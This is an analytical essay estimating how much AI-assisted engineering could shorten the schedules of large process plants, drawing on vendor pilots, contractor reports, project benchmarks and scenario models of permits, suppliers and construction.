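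The consultancy BCG sells a tool that compares engineering drawings with technical standards and looks for parts that are stronger or more expensive than necessary. In a pilot at a mining company, the tool checked each design in about two minutes and found violations that experts had missed. BCG doesn't report how many of the tool's warnings were wrong. If most were wrong, engineers could spend more time dismissing them than the tool saved.

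McKinsey's *Reimagining engineering to deliver more projects, more efficiently* describes a larger saving in equipment sizing, from software that predates the current AI models. An oil company in Asia automated the design of connections between seabed wells and existing platforms. This cut the time needed for a good first design from about 12 weeks to less than a day, although engineers still had to refine it. This kind of work suits automation because much of it involves calculating a component's size and choosing one from a catalog.

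### Pipe routing in practice

*AI driven engineering* (2026), from the software supplier AVEVA, contains presentations by three companies that tried AVEVA's pipe-routing tool. A designer enters the pipe specification, the two end points and the obstacles, and the tool proposes a route through the 3D model.

The Brazilian firm AP Consultoria tried the pipe-routing tool on an industrial project with more than 70 pipes and 9,000 obstacles. The tool routed 18 lines, averaging about six meters, and took about six minutes for each. Half of the routes avoided collisions with other objects, though another slide in the same presentation gives the share as 44 percent, which would be eight routes instead of nine. A third of the routes needed little or no work by a designer. Overall, the firm reports 12 percent less modeling time.

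Forzy, another engineering firm, reports that the tool cut the time per line by about 67 percent, counting the time to review and correct the route. The tool worked well on short connections within one area but had trouble with long routes and changes of level. The third company, Tecnimont, belongs to the Italian engineering contractor MAIRE and builds large process plants. It found the tool usable only in simplified cases.

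The 67 percent and 12 percent savings are compatible, because a large saving on each simple line can be a small saving on a project with many difficult lines. If AP's 12 percent applied to all piping work, which may take 30 to 40 percent of engineering hours, it would reduce total engineering hours by about 4 or 5 percent. This estimate is probably too high, since piping engineers also do stress calculations and order materials.

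### Adoption by contractors

Bluebeam, which sells software to the architecture, engineering and construction industry, surveyed 1,000 of the industry's professionals in late 2025. Only 27 percent used AI in their operations, but 94 percent of those planned to use it more in 2026, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers. The survey doesn't separate plant designers from architects or builders, or design work from other uses. More firms probably use AI now, since it has improved a lot in the past year.

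Bechtel, the contractor on Corpus Christi Stage 3, is one of the more advanced users of AI. Before crews can build from a design model, planners must divide it into work packages, each with its own tasks, materials and workers. Bechtel's AI agent proposes the division and specialists adjust it. David Wilson, a manager at the company, told ASCE that dividing the model this way takes minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. The agent can also update the packages when site conditions change. Another Bechtel agent estimates how a change in scope will affect a project, based partly on which materials the company has already bought. Wilson gave no figures for errors or for the effect on any project's completion date.

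Bechtel also uses a language model to search equipment manuals, which can run to thousands of pages per machine. Wilson says this turns days of work into minutes. At the Norwegian field Yggdrasil, Aker BP uses AI agents to extract data during commissioning, according to Forrester's *Cognite Lets Customers Demonstrate The Power Of Industrial AI*. Both uses are similar to checking vendor documents, where a tool would compare a supplier's drawings with the purchase specification. Neither company's account includes an error rate. AP Consultoria tested an assistant that answers questions from software manuals and found that 87 percent of its answers were correct. At that error rate, an engineer would still have to look up every anchor-bolt position before anyone poured concrete.

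Adopting AI tools can take months. MAIRE's subsidiary Tecnimont began working with AVEVA in July 2025, spent about seven months setting up the software and started testing it in February 2026. Marco Pecoraro, who leads the effort, considered the question-answering assistant mature but thought the pipe-routing tool was not yet ready. Autodesk, which also supplies software to MAIRE, quotes Pecoraro as saying that MAIRE's new way of working "shortens schedule durations", without saying by how much. More than 200 of MAIRE's roughly 10,800 employees are preparing over 100 AI tools for wider use.

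*Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* (Chakraborty, November 2026) reported that two of the world's large plant contractors, MAIRE and Fluor (the contractor on Quest), were still developing tools for planning, checking piping diagrams against requirements and reviewing 3D models.

### Hours, weeks and finish dates

The reported savings are hard to compare because they measure different things.

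| Case | Reported saving | What became shorter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Consultoria, pipe routing | 12% | Labor on 3D modeling | Pilot with 18 routes |
| Forzy, pipe routing | About 67% per line | Labor on suitable lines | Company's own test |
| Asian oil company, subsea design | 12 weeks to less than a day | Time to a first design | McKinsey's account |
| Bechtel, work packages | Days or weeks to minutes or hours | One planning task | Company's statement |
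| Petrochemical plant, construction planning | 3 weeks | Critical path | McKinsey's account |

Only the last case concerns a finish date. McKinsey says the software "identified the opportunity" to save three weeks on a $300 million plant, which leaves open whether the builders achieved it. Three weeks would be about 2 percent of a 30-month construction schedule. The saving would come from better construction planning, so it has little to do with design.

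Project finish dates will not show the effect of current AI on design for years. A 41-month project that started in mid-2025 with these tools would not finish until late 2028. Until then, the length of the design phase is the most informative measure, but none of the five cases reports it for a whole plant.

Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, address the whole design and think AI could one day cut plant engineering from years to weeks. They say early industrial pilots point to "substantially faster" design iterations, but the details are confidential. Demeyer, who ran those pilots, founded a company that is developing software for this kind of work.

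### What holds up a finished design

Schweidtmann and Demeyer expect checking to become the slowest part of engineering, because agents can propose designs faster than people can review them. Some contractors think it already is. In *Autonomous AI review to accelerate first production*, Waters presents the views of Wassim Ghadban, head of AI and digital engineering at the contractor Kent. He says engineers produce documents quickly, but these then pass through reviews by different disciplines, companies and offices. He attributes much of the delay to coordinating these groups and resolving inconsistencies between their work.

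AI could remove much of this delay. If a program finds the inconsistencies before the first review, fewer documents will need another round. All disciplines could also review at once instead of in turn. But Ghadban is promoting AI review, and some comments reflect disagreements about what the owner wants, which a consistency check can't settle.

An engineer then has to sign the design. In the Bluebeam survey, 43 percent of respondents still relied on physical signatures and approvals. Electronic signatures would fix this without AI, but the engineer also has to be confident in the design before signing. If checking each of a mid-size refinery's 15,000 to 25,000 isometric drawings took ten minutes, ten reviewers would need six to ten weeks, while fifty would need one or two. The owner could save most of this time by hiring more reviewers, if it could find enough experienced ones. Reviewers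 might also check only a sample of the routine drawings once AI had a good record on them.

Liability is harder to automate. Schweidtmann points out that when one agent drafts a design and another accepts it, as happened with the ammonia plant, no person has taken responsibility, although current codes assume that someone has. McKinsey's *How AI is reshaping the future of the AEC industry* predicts that contracts, insurers and clients will restrict the use of AI before regulators do. Firms will need records of what the AI did, which data it used and who approved the result. Insurers would be more willing to cover such designs if AI were more reliable, but they would first want evidence from real plants, which takes years to collect. Lawmakers would also have to decide who may approve a design.

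Another obstacle for projects at existing plants is that the drawings are often out of date, so engineers have to work out what is there from old scans and site visits before they can design a new connection. AI can help read the scans, and AP Consultoria expects future versions of the routing tool to use laser measurements of existing equipment. But lasers measure only exposed surfaces, so crews still have to dig to find buried pipes and test old steel to see how much has corroded.

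Waiting for replies from other firms may be the obstacle that improves most slowly. A compressor maker, for example, may adopt AI much later than the plant designers who need its data. Even when both have AI, they may not want to connect their systems. In the Bluebeam survey, 42 percent of respondents named the security of shared data as a top challenge. Companies can shorten some of these waits without AI. McKinsey describes a large oil company that cut the time to design a horizontal well from 26 weeks to 13 by changing its working methods, which included putting its main suppliers on the same team as its own engineers.

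Contractors may also have little reason to hurry, because many charge by the hour and halving the hours on a job would halve the revenue from it. Schweidtmann and Demeyer expect them to start selling verified designs instead of time, and McKinsey recommends fixed fees or payments tied to results. Under a fixed fee, a contractor would keep the savings from fewer hours but would still need another reason to deliver the design early.

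## How much elapsed time nearly free design could remove

Companies that have tried AI in plant engineering report hours saved on individual tasks, but none has yet reported an earlier finish date for a whole plant. Any estimate of the months saved must therefore come from the benchmarks and project histories, which show how long each phase takes and what delays it.

### The cases side by side

The work before front-end engineering design (FEED) takes 40 percent or more of total delivery time on the average oil and gas production project, according to *IPA Turns 30* (2017), a newsletter issue from Independent Project Analysis (IPA). The issue doesn't give the duration in months. Neeraj Nandurdikar, then director of IPA's oil and gas business, recommended strong project teams that can decide quickly, which suggests that slow decisions take up a good part of that time.

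| Case | Front end (months) | Execution (months) | Front end's cost share | Engineering's cost share | What the design waited for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest | About 40 | 30–41 | 11% (engineering only) | 27% | Regulatory approval |
| Megaprojects (Merrow) | – | – | 3–5% | – | Funding, partners |
| Site projects (Marton) | – | – | 8–9% | – | Funding, staff |
| Construction Industry Institute studies | – | – | – | 5–20% | Agreed objectives, vendor data, rights of way |
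| Alaska LNG, 2014 plan | 72–84 | About 60 | 4–8% | – | Field seasons, pipe tests, permits |
| Contractor's piping-based schedule | – | 41 | – | About 15%, with management | Bids, vendor data, pipe |
| Martin Linge | 3 | 113 | – | – | Nothing (the owners went ahead without it) |
| Johan Sverdrup, phase 1 | 12 | 56 | – | – | Choice of crane ship |
| Plaquemines, phase 1 | 65–76 | 53 | – | – | Export permit, probably customers and lenders |
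| Zhangzhou 1 | – | 63 | – | – | – |

The month counts have different start and end points. The front end starts at the funding application for Quest, the choice of concept for the two Norwegian fields, and the export application for Plaquemines. Execution ends at mechanical completion in the contractor's schedule and at start-up or commercial operation elsewhere. For Zhangzhou 1, a repeat reactor, execution starts at first concrete.

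In most of these cases, the front end accounts for a few percent of a megaproject's cost but can take around half of the planned time. Designers wait for permits, suppliers' data and the owner's decisions, and these waits delay plants that have little else in common.

The front end varies from 3 months to 84, partly because the starting points differ. Execution varies much less, and every case except Martin Linge falls between two and a half and just over five years. The two plants with repeated designs, Plaquemines and Zhangzhou 1, are not among the shortest, as they should be if design labor set the pace of execution.

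Only Quest has a figure in every column, and its 11 percent covers only the engineering done before 2012, not the rest of the front-end cost. No single project has all the data needed for an estimate, so the inputs below come from several.

### An upper limit on the saving

Suppose that phase i of a project contains dᵢ months in which design labor is on the critical path, and that AI makes this labor s times faster. Each of those months shrinks to 1/s of a month, so

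time saved ≤ Σ dᵢ(1 − 1/s)

The sum is a ceiling on the time saved because the project can't finish before the old critical path does, and that path shortens by exactly this amount. If design becomes infinitely fast, the ceiling is the sum of the dᵢ. Doubling the speed of design gives half of that, and a tenfold speed-up gives 90 percent, so going from ten times faster to a thousand times faster adds little.

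Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Here, p is the critical design months divided by the project's total length. If p is 20 percent, even instant design makes the project only 1.25 times as fast.

Amdahl's law describes a job whose parts follow one another. A construction project has many chains of tasks running at once, and if the longest is shortened enough, another sets the finish date. In the five-task schedule with 18 months of detailed engineering, Amdahl's law says that making the 28 months of design ten times faster could save at most 25 months, but the plant opens only 11 months earlier because it still has to wait for the compressor. Detailed engineering stops being the constraint once it is 12.5 percent faster.

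When several chains of dependent tasks are about equally long, the chain with the least design labor limits how much time the project can save. A planner who studies only the chain with the most design labor will overestimate the saving.

The ceiling assumes that the tasks and their order stay the same. It excludes savings from a better design, such as less rework or a plant that is faster to build.

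### A plant that takes six and a half years

The scenarios below use one large onshore process plant. Its execution takes 41 months, from the start of the EPC contract to mechanical completion, as in the piping-based schedule. Scaling the front end of Khurshid's refinery to match this execution time gives 5 months for feasibility, 5 for concept design, 10 for FEED and 11 for tendering. The owners make the final investment decision (FID) at the end of tendering. The whole plan takes six years.

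Real projects run late, and a delay of 6 months is a reasonable allowance. Mishra gives 3 to 6 months for a routine onshore project, and Munshi's average slip of 18 percent would add about 7 months here. The 6-month delay brings the total to 78 months.

The scenarios differ in what AI speeds up:

| Part of the project | Months today | Saved: drafting only | Saved: faster suppliers too | Saved: no late design either |
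|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility, concept and FEED | 20 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Tendering and investment decision | 11 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Execution as planned | 41 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Delay beyond the plan | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **78** | **11 (14%)** | **19 (24%)** | **22 (28%)** |
| New length | – | 67 | 59 | 56 |

**Drafting only.** The project team's own drafting and calculation take almost no time, and everyone else works as before. In George's survey, this kind of work makes up about 45 percent of front-end activity-days. That share of the 20 months before tendering would be 9 months, but the scenario removes only 6 because some of the work runs alongside surveys and price inquiries that take just as long. It removes another 5 months from execution, based on the contractor's schedule, where the foundations become the bottleneck. Looking only at the piping chain would give a saving of 9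 months in execution and 15 in total.

**If suppliers are also faster**, equipment makers return certified data on the day of the order, the owner and contractor review documents quickly, and bidders price their work faster. Regulators take as long as before. In George's survey, information and prices from other firms took about 20 percent of activity-days, or 4 of the 20 months, and the scenario halves that. It also cuts tendering from 11 months to 7. A larger cut seems unlikely in the present market, since Mishra describes few bidders, long negotiations and contractors who are wary of fixed prices.

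In execution, faster bids and approvals let the contractor order the main equipment in month 2. If most of it is standing 15 months later, pipe erection reaches full speed in month 17 instead of month 24, a saving of 7 months. The equipment is now the bottleneck, so the saving falls to 4 months if the equipment takes 18 months. It rises to 9 if the equipment takes 12, because the foundations then become the bottleneck again.

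**Design also stops causing delays.** Engineering finishes on time, and crews no longer rebuild what the designers got wrong. Some of this would happen in the other scenarios too, since designers who need no time can't fall behind for lack of staff, but listing it separately shows how much it adds. The scenario assumes that design causes three months of the six-month delay. That figure is a guess, but it is within the two to five months that seemed plausible for Norwegian platforms.

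Complete design doesn't guarantee an achievable schedule. In the same newsletter issue as Wertz's article, two IPA analysts describe a pharmaceutical megaproject whose engineering and planning were about as good as possible. Based on similar projects, its planned schedule still had less than a one-in-six chance of success, and the team persuaded the business to relax it.

### Varying the front end

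The most uncertain input is how much of the 20 months before tendering is spent waiting for design labor. Engineering in the narrow sense was only 13 percent of George's activity-days, which would be about 3 months. The broadest definition of desk work gives 61 percent, or 12 months.

| Design labor in the 20 months | Drafting only | Faster suppliers too | No late design either |
|---|---|---|---|
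| 3 months | 8 (10%) | 16 (21%) | 19 (24%) |
| 6 months | 11 (14%) | 19 (24%) | 22 (28%) |
| 12 months | 17 (22%) | 25 (32%) | 28 (36%) |

A longer front end would affect the savings less than one might expect. If pre-FEED took 40 percent of the planned time, as IPA's figure implies, it would last about 41 months instead of 10, and the whole project would last 109 months. If design labor accounted for the same share of the extra months as of the other months, nearly free drafting alone would save about 20 months, or 18 percent. If the owners spent all the extra months making decisions, it would still save 11 months, or 10 percent.

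A slow permit changes the result more. Suppose the team needs 8 months to prepare its application, 2 of which are design labor, and the regulator then takes 30 months. FID comes in month 38 instead of month 31, and the project takes 85 months. Faster FEED and tendering save no time, because both finish while the regulator is still reviewing the application. The saving drops to 7 months (8 percent) for drafting only, 9 months (11 percent) with faster suppliers, and 12 months (14 percent) without late design. This may be the more realistic case for a gas terminal or a pipeline, as Venture Global's permits show.

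### How gains pass through in software

Software offers a check on this reasoning, because programmers adopted AI earlier than plant designers and leave records of every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier.

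Developers who used every type of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, recorded 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50 percent more projects but released only 30 percent more software. These figures slightly overstate the gap between commits and releases, because the researchers did not calculate the unsupervised agents' effect on releases (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Without those agents, commits rose by 140 percent, still far more than releases.

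Demirer and his co-authors say the loss occurs because people still have to review the code, merge it and decide when a product is ready. They express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If the elasticity were zero, extra code couldn't make up for a shortage of reviewers at all, while at higher values it can to some extent.

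An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 limits how much output can grow from adding code alone. If the two inputs have equal weights, a simplifying assumption, output equals (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the amount of code and H is human effort. Both start at 1. With H unchanged, increasing C by 180 percent, to 2.8, raises output by 24 percent. That is nearly all of the possible gain, because an infinite amount of code would raise output by only 26 percent.

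Plant design has the same structure, with reviewers, suppliers and crews working after the designers. But the software study measures how much developers release, not how long one product takes, so its percentages can't be converted into months. The researchers also warn that their estimates may not apply outside software. Plants might benefit less from faster design, because a contractor can't install a flawed pressure vessel and repair it the next day, as a programmer can with an app. They might also benefit more, because a plant's one design already has a buyer. The new apps in the study attracted no more total use, so part of the software problem may be lack of demand.

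Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers to move people to the later stages where work piles up. An engineering contractor could likewise retrain some of its drafters as reviewers, or send them to suppliers' factories to chase deliveries.

### Reorganizing projects around cheap design

So far, the project has kept its usual order, in which engineers design for a particular site, manufacturers make equipment to fit the design, and crews build what they are given. That order makes sense when design is expensive, because owners don't want to pay for drawings they may never use. If drawings cost almost nothing, owners could arrange the work differently.

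An owner could prepare hundreds of complete plant designs for different sizes, climates and feedstocks before it has a site or a buyer, and pick one when an opportunity appears. Wertz recommends a modest version to companies that bid for energy projects, in which a standing team for each technology prepares the concepts and looks for places to invest.

Starting with a finished design lets the owner survey the site and apply for permits immediately. That might save another 4 months of the front end in the example, though this is a guess. Someone would still have to drill the soil, find customers and obtain the permit. Alaska LNG's pipeline had gone 11 months without an investment decision after its engineering was finished.

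Wertz also writes that a company can keep improving its technology, which makes it hard to settle on suppliers, or freeze a model and risk falling behind. Nearly free design would only partly remove this choice. AI could update the drawings every week, but suppliers would still prefer to make the same machine as last time, which they can do faster.

**AI could design the plant around machines that are already available or nearly finished.** It could search for spares, canceled orders and units that a factory is about to complete. Their dimensions would be known from the start. If securing the machines took a month, foundation work could begin in month 1, and execution would take 10 months less than today, instead of 7 months less.

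Few large compressors and reactors are in stock, because they are costly and makers seldom build them without an order. A machine that doesn't quite suit the process also wastes energy for decades. The first few owners to try this would use up the stock, and later owners would again have to wait for machines to be built. Mishra hears that suppliers are stretched and not investing in more capacity. A large owner could order standard machines years ahead and assign them to plants later, but it would be paying for them all that time.

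**AI could find layouts that are quicker to build.** It could compare thousands and choose one that spreads the work out, needs fewer welds on site or lets more crews work side by side. If crews could erect 8 percent of the pipe each month instead of 6, the main stretch of pipe erection would take about 8 months instead of 11.

This is probably the most valuable of the three ideas, because it shortens construction itself. Construction would still have to wait for welders, cranes and, if the plant came in modules, space in a fabrication yard. AI would also need to learn what slows crews down, which construction managers often know but haven't recorded. Munshi reports that only 45 percent of the projects in IPA's sample had an owner's construction manager assigned at authorization.

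Adding the three ideas to the most favorable scenario would shorten the project to about 46 months, 41 percent less than today. Most of the remaining time goes to permits, tendering, foundations and pipe erection. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that all three ideas work at once and that no regulator obstructs them.

### AI that does more than design

Much faster growth would require AI to speed up physical work as well. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could do this. They call the note rough and say they are less confident in its methods than usual.

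In their account, AI would first direct human workers, using cameras and sensors to advise each one, plan whole factories and coordinate large projects. They estimate that workers could become about twice as productive and organizations about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as office jobs disappear. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Much later, very small machines might double in number within days or weeks.

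For the example plant, more productive crews could matter more than free design. If AI doubled the crews' productivity, it could save up to 11 of the 23 months from pipe fabrication to mechanical completion, about twice what nearly instant drafting saves in execution. The crews would still need room to work, and the equipment would have to arrive earlier.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots and the factories that make them could at first double in about a year. One of their two methods starts from American manufacturing, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as its buildings and machines. At that rate, the sector would need about two years to produce new capital worth as much as what it already has. They expect abundant AI to shorten this time by a factor of 2 to 4.

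The comparison leaves out the delay between paying for a plant and using it. In a simple model, where capital produces a times its own value each year and new capital takes L years to start working, the growth rate r satisfies r = a·e^(−rL). If a is 1, capital doubles about every 8 months with no delay and every 2.3 years with a four-year delay. Cutting the delay by 25%, roughly the reduction in the more favorable scenarios, makes it three years and shortens the doubling time to 2.0 years. Faster design would help an industrial expansion but would not be enough to produce one by itself.

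Davidson and Hadshar do consider construction time. They note that factories now take one to two years to build, but that ambitious companies have built complex ones in under a year, and they allow for the extra cost of building faster. They also expect existing factories to switch to making robots, which avoids the wait at first. A robot factory is simpler than a refinery or a gas terminal, but the expansion would eventually need more steel, chemicals and power, and the plants that supply those take longer to build. In a later conversation, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the limits that natural resources might set.

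### Returns to intelligence and the pace of institutions

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks how much more gets done when intelligence becomes plentiful. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator inspired by the essay, lists the five limits he names: experiments that take real time, missing data, problems that are complex by nature, human constraints and the laws of physics.

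In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI, which includes being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such a system could easily design a plant. On Alaska LNG, it would still have run into most of the five limits, because the team had to bend real pipe, drill frozen ground in summer and wait for the state to say where communities would take gas.

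Amodei doesn't treat the limits as permanent, and some of his critics think he gives them too much weight, because millions of very fast AI workers would look for ways around each one. The plant example partly supports these critics. Keeping machines in stock gets around a slow factory, and a better layout gets around a crowded site. But AI workers who found these workarounds would still need money or someone's consent to use them.

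Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on consent. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends mainly on how fast people and organizations change. They criticize the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and cite Amodei's essay as an example. That seems a little unfair, because the essay discusses obstacles at length, although it predicts very fast progress despite them.

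Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who name a bottleneck and stop there. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. They call this the starting point of the analysis, because the next question is whether trials could be made faster.

The same question applies to permits, and the 85-month project shows how much time is at stake. If permits stay slow, fast design and fast suppliers save 9 months. If the regulator instead halves its review to 15 months and design stays as it is, the project saves 7 months, because tendering becomes the constraint again. Doing both saves 24 months, or 28 percent, rather than the 16 months the separate savings add up to, because each change removes a constraint that limited the other.

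A regulator could save part of those 15 months by using AI to read applications and draft its own reports. Saving the rest would mean shortening hearings, consultations and court challenges, which exist to give people affected by a plant time to object. How much of that time to give up is a political decision, however fast design becomes.
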